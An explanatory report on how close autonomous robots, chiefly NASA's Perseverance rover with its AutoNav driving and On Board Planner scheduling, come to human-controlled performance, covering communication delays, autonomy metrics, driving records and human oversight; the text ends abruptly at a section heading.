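# How close autonomous robots are to human-controlled performance in space exploration and other remote work

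## What does it mean for a robot to match human control at a distance?

Robots work in places that people cannot easily reach, such as Mars, the Moon, orbit, the deep sea and damaged nuclear plants. For most of these robots' history, people have directed them from somewhere safer. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues observe in *MOSAIC* (2026) that robots for space exploration, rescue and hazardous sites still run mainly under remote control, with some software assistance.

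A robot is autonomous to the extent that it makes decisions a person would otherwise make, within goals and limits that people have set. Its level of autonomy usually differs between tasks, such as driving, moving its arm, and choosing which rock to look at. The meaning of "as good as human control" also varies, because the human may be a team on another planet, an operator with a joystick, or a geologist standing next to the rock.

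### Why distance matters

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so better equipment cannot shorten the delay between Earth and Mars. The planets lie between 55 and 400 million kilometres apart, and *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (Masood, Gupta and Vasisht, 2026) converts that distance into a one-way delay of roughly 3 to 22 minutes. NASA has also given the range as 4 to 24 minutes. An operator sees a hazard in a camera image only after this delay, and the command to stop takes just as long to reach the robot. Perseverance, the car-sized NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021, moves at about 4.2 centimetres per second, so it would travel between 15 and 110 metres after taking the image and before receiving the command.

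The Moon is far closer than Mars, but still too far away for direct joystick control from Earth. Light makes the round trip in a few seconds, and communications systems add to the delay. *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars* (Trimble, 2017) puts the total at six seconds to more than forty, varying in ways that operators cannot always predict. A rover as slow as Perseverance would travel 25 centimetres in six seconds and about 1.7 metres in forty. Trimble concluded that a driver on Earth can operate a rover in near real time at best.

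Light delay is only one of the limits on communication with Mars rovers. A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, so light delay alone would allow about thirty exchanges a sol even when the planets are farthest apart. Missions get far fewer. A rover's direct link to Earth carries only hundreds of bits per second, as Masood and colleagues explain, so most data goes through science orbiters that also serve as relays, in roughly a dozen brief contacts a week. The orbiters send the data to the Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas in California, Spain and Australia that many missions share. Relays can also be lost, as when NASA gave up on MAVEN in June 2026 after six months without contact. When the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, it can block communication for up to two weeks.

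As a result, Perseverance's operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California have at most one chance to send commands each sol, as they report in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022). Sometimes one batch of commands has to last for several sols.

### One command cycle on Mars

A command cycle is one round of receiving data, deciding, sending commands and waiting for the outcome. It begins when the rover has finished its work for the sol and transmits images and engineering data to a passing orbiter, which stores them and forwards them to Earth. A downlink team there works out where the drive stopped, what the arm did and what condition the rover is in. This usually takes two or three hours.

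Meanwhile, the day's planning starts with a kickoff meeting. According to NASA, one team member records each decision so that the next day's planners know what changed and why. The planners include engineers, scientists, robotics specialists and instrument teams across North America and Europe. *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover* describes the shared software tool they use to assemble the day's activities.

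Engineers called rover planners then turn the wish list into driving and arm commands. For a drive, they sketch a path in a three-dimensional view of the terrain built from the rover's stereo images and from orbital pictures. They draw keep-out zones around hazards that do not show in the shape of the ground, since the rover's software cannot detect those. Stored templates expand the sketch into commands, which can run to thousands of lines for complicated activities. The planners simulate the outcome and check the commands against the mission's flight rules.

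According to NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*, the last task of the shift is to review exactly when the finished commands will be sent to Mars. A reserved antenna on Earth must be pointing at Mars when Perseverance powers up and turns its own antenna towards Earth. Once the commands are sent, the rover carries out the plan, and nobody on Earth can intervene until the next data arrive.

Software can take over steps of this cycle without the rover making any more decisions itself. In December 2025, JPL engineers had Claude, a general-purpose AI model, write the waypoints for two drives totalling about 400 metres, a job rover planners normally do. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers ran the waypoints through their usual simulation, made minor changes and sent them to the rover. The planning still took place on Earth, within the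 same daily cycle.

### Kinds of behaviour and kinds of control

Six terms recur in what follows. Two describe what the robot does:

- Scripted behaviour is carrying out steps fixed in advance, including branches that designers wrote for foreseen cases. Example: Perseverance drove five metres off the small helicopter it had just set down, under commands that would clear certain errors and try again.
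- Adaptive behaviour is choosing actions from what the robot senses, including in situations for which nobody wrote a specific step. Example: Perseverance's self-driving mode, AutoNav, maps the ground and finds its own way around a rock.

The other four describe the part people play:

- Delayed control is control by a distant team that sends a batch of commands and sees the result minutes or hours later. Example: the Mars cycle above.
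- Live remote control, or teleoperation, is control by a person who steers from moment to moment with little delay. Example: an operator in the quarry trial of Oberacker and colleagues moved a robot's arm with a hand controller to turn over small rocks.
- Supervisory control means that a person sets goals and limits and the robot carries out the steps. Example, from *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026): astronauts on the International Space Station picked task commands for Rollin' Justin, a robot on Earth, which planned and executed them locally.
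- Shared autonomy means that a person and the robot's software both contribute to the same movement. Example: an operator walks a robot forward while its software keeps it from hitting an obstacle.

Scripted and adaptive behavior are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The helicopter drive could recover from an error, which looks adaptive, but somebody had foreseen the error and written the response. The planners had also decided in advance which faults the rover must not clear, such as a failed mechanism. AutoNav is adaptive in that no person wrote the path it takes, but people did write the rules it uses to build its map and judge slopes. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from a workshop on future missions, describes present planetary autonomy as largely "model-based and preconfigured". A rover can respond to a new arrangement of rocks,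 but it does not revise its methods when it meets a fundamentally new kind of ground.

Delayed and supervisory control also overlap, because "delayed" describes the link and "supervisory" describes how the work is divided. A Mars team works over a delayed link whether it specifies every arc of a drive or sends only a destination, but only the second is supervisory control. Supervisory control can be useful even without a delay. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) proposes it for astronauts on the Moon, who will have other things to watch while an arm collects rocks. The astronaut chooses the target and authorises each action, and the arm plans the approach and the motion.

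### Autonomous at one thing, directed at another

Perseverance is much more autonomous in some functions than in others. It has covered about 90 percent of its distance autonomously, according to Ono and colleagues, but people on Earth still check every arm movement for collisions before the arm moves. Placing instruments and taking samples also depend on planning from the ground. This caution makes sense because those jobs involve contact, tight clearances and serious consequences if something fails.

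Even driving involves several functions. In the simplest mode that Verma and colleagues describe, the rover turns its wheels by an amount computed beforehand and processes no images on the way. Planners can add visual odometry, in which the rover tracks features in its camera images to measure how far it has actually moved and whether it is slipping. This improves its position estimate, but the rover still follows the path that people drew. In guarded mode, it can also stop if its map shows that the next step is unsafe. The rover chooses a different path only in AutoNav, and people still choose the destination.

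Greater physical ability does not show that a robot can match human control either. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats a robot's authority to decide, its range of possible actions and its dependence on outside support as separate dimensions. A rover with a better arm could do more kinds of work while people on Earth still made every decision.

### Three human standards

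A comparison with human control can use any of three standards. The first is delayed control, which is how people run Mars rovers today. A distant team has many specialists, good simulations and hours to debate, but it cannot react to anything within the same Martian day. The second is live control, in which an operator sees the robot's surroundings in real time and can correct a movement halfway through, though only through the robot's sensors and limbs. The third is a person on the spot, who needs no communications link and can walk around a rock, pick it up and change their mind.

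For driving, the answer depends on the standard of comparison. During Perseverance's first 50 sols, before engineers had commissioned its vision software for driving, planners could take it no more than 30 metres from its starting point in a sol, because they could not locate hazards confidently beyond that. By sol 200 the rover had driven 167 metres in one sol by itself, much farther than that form of delayed control had allowed. But it was still far slower than a person on the spot. AutoNav averaged 106 metres an hour over those early months, a distance someone walking at four kilometres an hour covers in about a minute and a half.

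Terrain can reverse the first of these results. The team considered two routes to the ancient river delta in Jezero. One crossed a field of sand dunes and would have needed many short drives under human direction, and the team expected it to take almost three times as long as the other route, where AutoNav could drive. An average over all of a rover's driving partly reflects where people chose to let it drive itself. People also helped with the autonomous drives by picking the goal and marking the areas to avoid.

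How the three standards rank depends on the task. When a decision can wait and delay does little harm, specialists who discuss it for a day may well choose better than a lone operator would in seconds. Wang and colleagues note that people on the ground can usefully supervise a slow experiment in orbit, but a short-lived event is over before they can respond. A robot that only matches an average operator could therefore be a large gain for short-lived events and no gain when people on the ground have time to decide.

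Nobody can yet control a robot on Mars live, because the operators would have to be much closer, for instance in orbit around the planet. Comparisons with live control therefore have to come from other places.

### What to measure

Comparing a robot with a chosen human also requires deciding what to measure. *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (Richter, Oberacker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common set of measures for field tests of lunar and planetary robots. The quarry trial used many of them while one operator ran a 40-minute mission in a snowy Swiss quarry. The team had brought five robots, but water damage had already disabled one.

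Task success is the share of assigned tasks that the robots complete. In this study, they completed 14 of 17 scientific measurements, or 82 percent. Time also matters, because a robot that completes every task at a tenth of the speed has not matched human control. An intervention is any human action needed during a task to correct, rescue or redirect the robot. Richter and colleagues partly measured this as the share of mission time spent in unplanned manual operation, about 8 percent. Operator workload is the share of the mission that the person spends dealing with the robots. Questionnaires can measure how heavy the work feels, but the researchers decided against them, partly because field tests are stressful regardless of how the robots perform.

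Valid scientific return is harder to count than the other measures and easy to overlook beside them. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing an action from obtaining evidence that answers the question. A pump may run on command while the volume it delivered remains unknown, and a spectrometer may return good data from the wrong target. At the quarry, Husky, a wheeled robot with an X-ray instrument for identifying elements, did well by task success, completing six of its seven ground measurements. But the soil was wet, which a geologist on site might have noticed, and elements that the instrument cannot reliably detect dominated the readings, making them nearly useless for interpretation.

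### The autonomy ratio

For autonomy itself Richter and colleagues use a ratio:

autonomy ratio = 1 − IE / (IE + NT)

Interaction effort (IE) is the time a person spends interacting with the robot, and neglect tolerance (NT) is the time the robot then remains productive without further input. If an operator spends 10 minutes instructing a robot and it then works usefully for 50 minutes, the fraction IE / (IE + NT) is 10/60, or 0.17, and the autonomy ratio is 0.83.

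IE and NT come from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, in which Olsen and Goodrich wanted to know how much more a person can do with the same attention by using a robot. They called the fraction IE / (IE + NT) the robot's attention demand. Its inverse estimates how many such robots one person could run at once, six in this example, if switching between them takes no time or effort. They also noted that a communication delay is much like neglect, because in both cases the robot has to continue without new instructions.

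Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged that the measure can mislead. If a robot drives until it meets an obstacle and then waits, halving its speed doubles the time it can go without attention. NT rises from 50 minutes to 100 and the ratio from 0.83 to 0.91, although the robot has become worse at its job. Trust also affects the result, since a nervous operator steps in sooner and makes the same robot look less autonomous.

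Work done before the task starts is a larger omission. If one engineer spends six hours preparing that hour of robot activity, counting those hours raises IE to 370 minutes and lowers the ratio from 0.83 to 0.12. Olsen and Goodrich also regarded reprogramming a robot between runs as a form of interaction that takes a great deal of effort.

The quarry trial shows how such choices affect a real result. Oberacker and colleagues reported an autonomy ratio of 86 percent, although the operator was busy for 78.2 percent of the mission. The operator spent 31.4 percent of the time steering robots by hand, 19.5 percent troubleshooting and 27.3 percent actively monitoring, but the ratio counted only the first two as interaction. Divided among four robots, those two come to about 13 percent of each robot's time, roughly the share that the ratio leaves for human control, so both figures can be right.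 Time the robots spent working out what to do next raised the ratio because it counted as neglect tolerance, even though the same trial recorded it as downtime.

The ratio also does not distinguish scripted from adaptive behaviour, so on Mars it is nearly meaningless when applied to the sol alone. No one can intervene before the next commands go up, so IE is zero and the ratio is 1 for any plan that runs to its end, even a drive in which the rover turns its wheels by a precomputed amount and never checks where it is going. Anyone reporting an autonomy figure for a Mars rover therefore has to specify whether it includes the planners' hours on Earth.

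## How well do rovers drive themselves on Mars?

Driving is the task Mars rovers do with the least help, and Perseverance does far more of its driving alone than any earlier rover. Its self-driving mode, AutoNav, picks a path using a program called ENav (Enhanced Navigation), which Toupet, Ono and colleagues at JPL described in *IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics*.

People still prepare every drive. According to *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, by Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, rover planners usually choose the path for up to the first 30 metres, because they have fresh pictures of that ground. Beyond that, they place waypoints up to about 120 metres apart, and the rover finds its own way from one to the next.

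### From two pictures to a map

Perseverance drives in steps of about a metre. At the start of each step, a pair of cameras on its mast photographs the ground ahead from two slightly different positions. Software removes the lens distortion and lines up the images so that any point on the ground appears in the same row of both. For each small patch of the left image, it then searches along that row of the right image for the best match. The sideways shift between the two patches is the disparity, and McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues explain in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (2020) that a little triangulation turns it into a distance:

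distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras / disparity

Here the focal length and the disparity are both in pixels. A nearby rock shifts a lot between the two images, and a distant one hardly at all. If the disparity halves, the distance doubles, so a one-pixel matching error throws off the distance estimate much more for a distant rock than for a nearby one.

The software turns these distances into an elevation map, a grid with one height for each square of ground. To add each new pair of images to the map, the software needs a measurement of how far the rover has moved since the last pair. Counting wheel turns is inaccurate because wheels slip. Visual odometry is more accurate because it calculates the rover's movement from how features shift between one set of images and the next. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover a metre and the images show 80 centimetres of progress,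 the slip is 20 percent. Perseverance has used visual odometry for more than 99 percent of the distance it has driven, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues in *Roving on the Edge*, an account of the rover's operations up to December 2025.

### Choosing a path

ENav ranks about 1,700 possible paths, most within six metres of the rover, by factors such as travel time and roughness, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Checking that a path is safe takes far more computing than ranking it, so ENav normally checks only the top few.

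*MLNav* (2022) describes the drawbacks of this shortcut. ENav works down the list to a cut-off and takes the best path it has checked by then, so it can miss a better one further down. If the only safe path is at the bottom, ENav has to check all the others first. If it finds no safe path, the rover stops and people on Earth work out what to do.

The safety check is also a compromise, because the rover's computer is too slow for an exact one. An exact check would simulate how six wheels on a jointed suspension settle on uneven ground, at short intervals along every path. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu and Ghosh, 2018) proposes a method that needs less computation, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). ACE draws a box around the patch of ground where each wheel might stand and finds the highest and lowest points in the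 box. It uses those heights to calculate limits on how far the rover could tilt, how far its suspension could bend and how close its belly could come to the ground.

As a simplified example, suppose the ground in a left wheel's box lies between 10 and 30 centimetres above a reference level, and the ground in a right wheel's box, two metres away, lies between 0 and 10. The rover might stand level, or it might lean by as much as 30 centimetres over two metres, which is about 8.5 degrees. ACE uses the larger tilt. If that is within the limit, the rover is safe wherever its wheels land in the boxes.

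ENav enlarges the boxes where it predicts that the wheels will slip and towards the far end of a path, where the rover's position is harder to predict. Larger boxes include more rocks and hollows, which makes the calculated worst case worse. The method therefore rejects some paths that the rover could have driven, most often on steep or rocky ground.

### Computing on the move

Every NASA rover has been able to drive itself to some extent. Sojourner, which landed in 1997, measured 20 points of terrain at each step and covered 104 metres in its whole mission. Spirit and Opportunity (2004) and Curiosity (2012) measured thousands of points but had to stand still for about two minutes at each step to process them. China's Zhurong (2021) did more than 40 percent of its early driving autonomously, at no more than about 15 metres per Martian day.

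Curiosity's planners rarely chose autonomy because it slowed the rover down. McHenry and colleagues give its speed as about 103 metres an hour without visual odometry or hazard avoidance, 46 with visual odometry, 15.7 with hazard avoidance and 11.3 with both. Slower driving left less time for science, so the team mostly used self-driving to add a few tens of metres at the end of a drive that people had planned.

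Curiosity's software treats the rover as a disc wide enough to contain it whichever way it faces, so it can rule out gaps that the wheels would fit through. This simplification works on open ground, but where rocks cover 15 percent of the surface, its chance of finding a 100-metre path falls almost to zero.

Perseverance has the same top speed and the same model of main processor as Curiosity. The processor runs at 133 megahertz, and routine housekeeping takes up about half of its capacity. IEEE Spectrum compares its power to a late-1990s iMac. JPL added a second processor of the same kind, with a programmable chip that does the heavy image processing, and rewrote the software so the rover can compute while its wheels turn.

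Perseverance plans its next step while driving the current one, starting from where it expects to be when the current step ends. The newest images in its map date from two steps before the one it is planning, but almost nothing moves on Mars, so their age poses little danger. Just before starting the new step, the rover checks its choice again against its latest position estimate. According to McHenry and colleagues, Perseverance would drive less than half as fast if it didn't compute while driving.

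### What counts as autonomous driving

Maimone and colleagues break down the rover's driving up to 11 December 2025 by mode:

| Mode | Who chooses the path | Distance (m) | Average speed (m/h) | Share of total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | The rover | 31,857.00 | 92.67 | 75.28% |
| Guarded | People, but the rover stops if it detects a hazard | 257.05 | 91.32 | 0.61% |
| Unguarded | People | 9,910.53 | 82.45 | 23.42% |

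The two main modes are used on different ground and for different purposes, so AutoNav's 12 percent advantage is not a like-for-like comparison with human planning. People plan the path themselves for short drives and for places where AutoNav cannot find a way through, and they use AutoNav for long stretches of easier ground. Difficult ground needs more steering, which slows the rover because it has to stop its drive wheels whenever it steers.

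An earlier version of the table gives another reason for caution. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) covers the mission up to September 2024 and divides the unguarded driving by which software was running in the background. Unguarded driving averaged 83 metres an hour overall, against 92 under AutoNav, but every subdivision that covered any distance averaged at least 99. The subdivisions account for all of the distance but leave out about 15 of the 88 hours, perhaps because the rover spent them turning or waiting. Without those hours, the rover averaged about 100 metres an hour on human-planned paths, which is faster than under AutoNav.

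Distance per sol is a better measure of what autonomy adds. Perseverance has driven up to 403 metres in one sol while avoiding hazards itself, but no more than 93 metres without checking for hazards. Planners can't see ground hidden behind hills and rocks, and their pictures lose detail with distance, whereas the rover can take new pictures as it drives.

Maimone and colleagues also write that over 90 percent of all driving "has been done autonomously", although their table gives 75.28 percent for hazard avoidance. The figures differ because, as the 2025 paper explains, a metre counts as autonomous if the rover drove it in hazard-avoidance mode, in guarded mode, or in unguarded mode with terrain mapping switched on. In September 2024 those shares were 75.08, 0.61 and 15.31 percent, for a total of 91 percent.

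In the last of these modes, the rover builds a map but follows the path that people sent. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026) write more carefully in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* that the self-driving system has been used "to execute or evaluate" 90 percent of the distance. The rover chose the path for about 75 percent of the distance, or 76 percent if guarded driving is included. By comparison, the earlier NASA rovers used self-driving for less than 7 percent of their distance, according to Rankin and colleagues.

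### The record drives

The longest sustained test of AutoNav, Perseverance's self-driving software, came in March and April 2022, when the team set science aside to reach the delta quickly. Perseverance drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols, farther than in the previous 13 months, and AutoNav planned 94.8 percent of the distance. Curiosity's fastest five kilometres took 240 sols. Perseverance was faster partly because its route around the dunes suited AutoNav.

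Snowdrift Peak was a harder test because this boulder field, about half a kilometre wide, was denser than any terrain the rover had crossed before. In 2023, people set the general route and the rover steered between the boulders itself. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* estimates that the crossing took about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed, though none has driven through the field. Going around it would have taken weeks, according to Tyler Del Sesto, an AutoNav engineer, in IFLScience's *Perseverance Sets a New Land Speed Record on Mars*.

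On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the most any rover has covered in a sol, and steered itself for 403 of those metres. The drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), so the rover averaged 94 metres an hour, barely above its usual average. The record came from a long driving day arranged by people on Earth, who started the drive as soon as the motors were warm. They also used the tilt of the ground to work out how late the rover could drive before the Sun entered the cameras' view, and timed a mid-drive compass correction so that the rover would not have to wait for the Sun to sink low enough.

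Perseverance broke the record for total distance driven on another world on 11 October 2026, when its odometer reached 45.22 kilometres (NASA, 2026). Opportunity had driven 45.16 kilometres before it stopped communicating in 2018. Opportunity took almost 15 years to cover that distance, while Perseverance took five and a half to pass it (collectSPACE, *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world*, 2026).

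Maimone and colleagues attribute Perseverance's pace partly to its computers and partly to a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites. Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, credits AutoNav alone, which slightly overstates its role. Different scientific priorities and damaged wheels have limited Curiosity's use of self-driving.

### Ground that stops the rover

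From 20 March to 24 May 2024, AutoNav could not drive Perseverance. The rover had entered an area with more rocks and with slopes steeper than 16 degrees, the most its settings allowed, and ENav could not find a path within its limits. Planners guided the rover by hand, one drive at a time, until it reached an ancient river valley where AutoNav worked again. On this terrain, human planners did better than the rover's software despite the delay in communicating with Mars.

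Engineers had based the 16-degree limit on the worst performance of a Curiosity test vehicle in pure sand, and it had hardly mattered for three years on the crater floor. In April 2024 JPL formed a group, the AutoNav Roundtable, to reconfigure ENav for harder terrain. The group changed command sequences and used large numbers of simulated drives to show that it could safely relax limits such as the maximum tilt. Later that year Perseverance climbed towards the crater rim and became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes above 20 degrees autonomously.

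Changes to the software itself took longer. A new version with 12 changes to ENav began running on Mars in August 2025, 16 months after the group first met. Engineers left some of the new features switched off because they had not finished testing them. Colleagues had removed wheel motors from the test rover on Earth to find out how long such motors last. People needed more than a year to adapt AutoNav to a new kind of terrain, although the program adjusts its path to the rocks in front of it within seconds.

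AutoNav can miss loose ground because it judges only shape, and a soft slope can look the same as a firm one in an elevation map. Human planners can miss the difference too. They expected an easy climb on Summerland Trail, a hill of 15 to 20 degrees that Perseverance climbed in autumn 2024, because the surface resembled ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the wheels had very little grip, and many drives ended early.

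The planners then noticed exposed rocks on the northern side and thought the ground there might be firmer. They reached it by driving the rover across the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once. They also changed AutoNav's slip limits so that it could keep driving with more than 50 percent slip. Human judgement was not always enough. At Midtoya, another sandy slope, slip exceeded 94 percent and the science team gave up on the bedrock it had wanted to study.

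Smooth ground can also stop the rover. In late November and early December 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of terrain with so few features to track that visual odometry failed 34 times. This stretch was less than 0.2 percent of the distance driven but produced 42 percent of the method's failures up to December 2025. Its success rate of 99.83 percent over the whole mission is therefore a poor guide to how it performs on unusual ground.

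Two drives in a row stopped early. For the third, eight sols after the first, planners switched off the protection that halts the rover when visual odometry fails, and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. They also knew from the previous drives that the ground was firm. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more visible detail.

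Researchers are trying to give the software some of this judgement. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) and *MLNav* both aim to rank ENav's candidate paths so that safe ones appear nearer the top of the list. Neither removes the ACE check. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) trains a model to recognise hazards that show in a picture but not in the shape of the ground, and adds the model's estimates to the costs that ENav uses to rank paths. The test rover, on Earth, had the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance and ran a modified version of its flight software. The small computer mounted on the test rover was not powerful enough to run the model, so the model ran on a separate graphics processor. Perseverance's own computers are much weaker than the test rover's small computer.

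### Knowing where the rover is

Visual odometry measures each step from the one before, so small errors accumulate. People mark the areas to avoid on maps made from orbit, so a rover whose position might be wrong by several metres has to stay that much further from each area. In March 2022, a route led between two craters that planners had marked as off limits. After 470 metres of driving over three sols, the rover's position had become so uncertain that no path was certain to avoid both craters, and the rover stopped.

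Until 2026, only people could correct the error in the rover's estimated position. Before each drive plan, specialists on Earth matched the rover's latest panorama to an orbital map by hand, which took a full command cycle. The longest drive without human review remained the 699.9 metres that Perseverance covered over three sols in April 2022. During that drive, planners extended the route each day without knowing where the rover had stopped the day before.

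Global localization lets the rover match its view to an orbital map on its own. After a drive, the rover takes five overlapping pairs of images all around it. Software projects them into an overhead view and slides it across the stored map to find where brightness and height match best. Another program has already used the Sun to determine the rover's heading, so the software only has to search north–south and east–west.

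Nash and colleagues tested the method on 264 panoramas from Mars. Its average error was 0.36 metres, and 99 percent of its answers fell within 0.93 metres of human specialists' answers. This is one of the few cases in Mars driving where software and people have done the same job on the same data. But the test took the human answers as correct, so it could show only how closely the software agreed with the specialists, not whether it was better.

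The calculation would take hours on Perseverance's main computer. The rover has a faster computer only because it carried the small helicopter Ingenuity to Mars. The helicopter's radio base station contains a Snapdragon 801, a commercial smartphone processor that runs more than 20 times as fast as the main computer and finishes the calculation in about three minutes. Sending the images to it over a slow cable takes another 30 minutes, but the rover can do other work during that time.

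The drawback is that this processor was not built to withstand radiation. In a trial in January 2025, two runs on the same images gave positions one millimetre apart. The difference was harmless, but the safety rules required identical answers, so the rover rejected both. Memory tests that began in June 2025 traced the problem to cells that slipped from 1 to 0 within seconds. Engineers eventually found at least 46 of these cells, probably damaged by years of radiation.

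They wrote a program that occupies the faulty parts of the memory so that nothing else can use them. New weak bits kept appearing, so they also relaxed the rule. The rover still runs the calculation at least twice, but it now accepts two answers that agree to within 10 centimetres. Most of the memory holds image brightness, where one wrong bit barely changes the final position. The radiation-hardened main computer compares the answers.

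The whole process first worked on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre autonomous drive. One image arrived corrupted and the first attempt failed, but the next two gave identical results. The rover shifted its estimated position by 1.27 metres and cut its uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5 metres. The process worked again two weeks later, with no failed attempts.

Vandi Verma, who leads the engineering of Perseverance's robotic operations, described the new ability as "kind of like giving the rover GPS" (Universe Today, *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*). Unlike GPS, it does not track the rover continuously. The plan is to run it once a sol, after the drive, and it works only where people have already sent up a map. With it, the rover does not need to wait for a specialist on Earth before the next sol's drive.

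## Can a rover plan its own day and its own route?

Perseverance's onboard software now schedules most of the rover's daily work, but people still choose the tasks. Engineers on Earth drew up the timetable until October 2023, when the software took over much of it. They still plan the rover's overall routes, although an AI model on Earth did much of this planning for two drives in December 2025.

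### Why fixed timetables waste time and energy

NASA's Mars rovers used to work from a master sequence, a list of commands with fixed times. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, explains that the sequence set when the rover woke up, warmed its motors, began each activity and went back to sleep. Planners could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be, so they allowed extra time and energy for everything. On Curiosity, activities used an average of 28 percent less than planners had allowed.

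Perseverance often stays awake during the spare time, which drains its battery because the rover uses more power when awake than its nuclear power source supplies. It naps during the sol to recharge.

Cautious forecasts also keep work out of the plan. Gaines's *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (2025) gives an example from Curiosity's sol 1170, when the forecast battery charge was too low for everything the team wanted to do. Planners cut back the weather observations and postponed or cancelled emptying a sample from an instrument.

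Heating makes the forecasts even harder. Motors and many instruments must be warm before the rover can use them safely, and warming them takes longer in the cold morning. A fixed timetable has to allow for a cold day, so the heaters run longer than necessary on a milder day.

### How the On Board Planner works

Perseverance had to get more done per sol than Curiosity, and JPL (2024) describes Simple Planner as part of the solution. Simple Planner includes new planning tools on Earth and a program on the rover, the On Board Planner. People now send the rover a list of up to 100 activities instead of a timetable. For each activity, they specify a priority, an expected duration, the range of times when it may run, and any activities that must come first. They also set limits on the battery, such as how much charge must remain when the next plan takes over.

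The On Board Planner turns this list into a timetable. It schedules the activities one at a time, in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the times at which people have allowed it to run, then rules out those when the activity would draw too much power at once, run the battery too low or break another constraint. It places the activity in one of the remaining slots, along with any heating it needs. It also schedules sleep, and can save energy by having two activities that use the same heated parts share one warm-up.

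The program never moves an activity once it has placed it. Suppose a panorama can start at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, a lower-priority sky observation must start at 10:00, and the two cannot overlap. If the program places the panorama at 10:00, the sky observation no longer fits, although starting the panorama half an hour later might have left room for both. A more thorough search would find that solution, but the rover's slow processor also runs about 90 other software tasks. With this shortcut, the program produces a schedule in about six seconds on average.

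A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and checks it about once a second. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller starts it early. If an earlier activity is still running, or a motor is still too cold, the controller waits. These small adjustments do not require a new schedule.

Larger surprises do. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (2025), Reich and Chien list what makes the rover reschedule:

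- a new plan takes effect or the rover wakes up
- an activity fails, or the rover stops it or cannot start it in time
- an activity ends much earlier or later than expected
- a timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake

The rover has rescheduled between 5 and 55 times a sol, averaging about 16. Because conditions on Mars keep changing while the program calculates, it leaves the next short stretch of the existing schedule alone and rearranges only what comes after.

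### A drive that ends 40 minutes early

A simplified example shows where the savings come from. Suppose planners expect a rover to drive from 11:00 to 13:00, take photographs for 20 minutes, and then sleep until a radio pass at 15:00. The ground is easier than expected, and the drive ends at 12:20.

| | Fixed timetable | On Board Planner | On Board Planner with an optional activity |
|---|---|---|---|
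| 12:20 | Waits, awake | Takes photographs | Takes photographs |
| 12:40 | Still waiting | Goes to sleep | Films the sky for 15 minutes |
| 12:55 | Still waiting | Asleep | Goes to sleep |
| 13:00 | Takes photographs | Asleep | Asleep |
| 13:20 | Goes to sleep | Asleep | Asleep |
| Sleep before 15:00 | 100 minutes | 140 minutes | 125 minutes |

The planner can let the rover sleep for all 40 minutes, or use 15 of them for an extra observation and still give the rover 25 minutes more sleep than the fixed timetable would. The real saving would be slightly smaller, because rescheduling takes a few seconds and the camera mast might still need warming at 12:20. The planner can move the photographs earlier only if people have allowed them to start at that time.

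The drive might also have ended early because something went wrong. People allow for this by setting a condition for each later activity. Photographs of the surroundings are useful wherever the rover stops, so they might require only that the drive has ended. Measuring a particular rock might require a successful drive, in which case the planner would skip the measurement after a failed one.

### Testing a rover that can change its plans

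With a fixed timetable, engineers can simulate the expected day and check the result. The On Board Planner makes this much harder because the day can go differently each time it reschedules. Engineers could not test every possible day, so they mostly tested one ability at a time, such as heating a motor while the rover sleeps.

The tests began in October 2021, about five years after development started. Engineers used a light simulator first, then the full flight software on ordinary workstations, then a copy of the rover's computer, and finally Perseverance's twin on Earth. They also reran plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600, this time with the planner in control. In testing the first version against 154 requirements, engineers found 57 anomalies, and several of the most serious involved heating. They corrected some anomalies in the software and handled others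 with new rules for operators.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the first three trials on Mars, which took place between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner had control for about half an hour, with dummy activities that moved nothing. In the second, it also handled sleep, heating and radio passes, and in the third it ran a whole sol of real work.

Even now, the planner cannot change the times of radio passes or command the motors or instruments directly. It starts command sequences that people have written, and the monitors that protect the rover from human mistakes also apply to the planner's choices.

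Regular use began on 5 October 2023. At first, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but they had to stay in order. Later, the planner could also change the order and fit in optional activities when it had time and energy to spare. Engineers never switched on some other features, including one for giving an activity a preferred time, because the benefit did not justify the effort of testing and adopting them.

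### What the planner has gained

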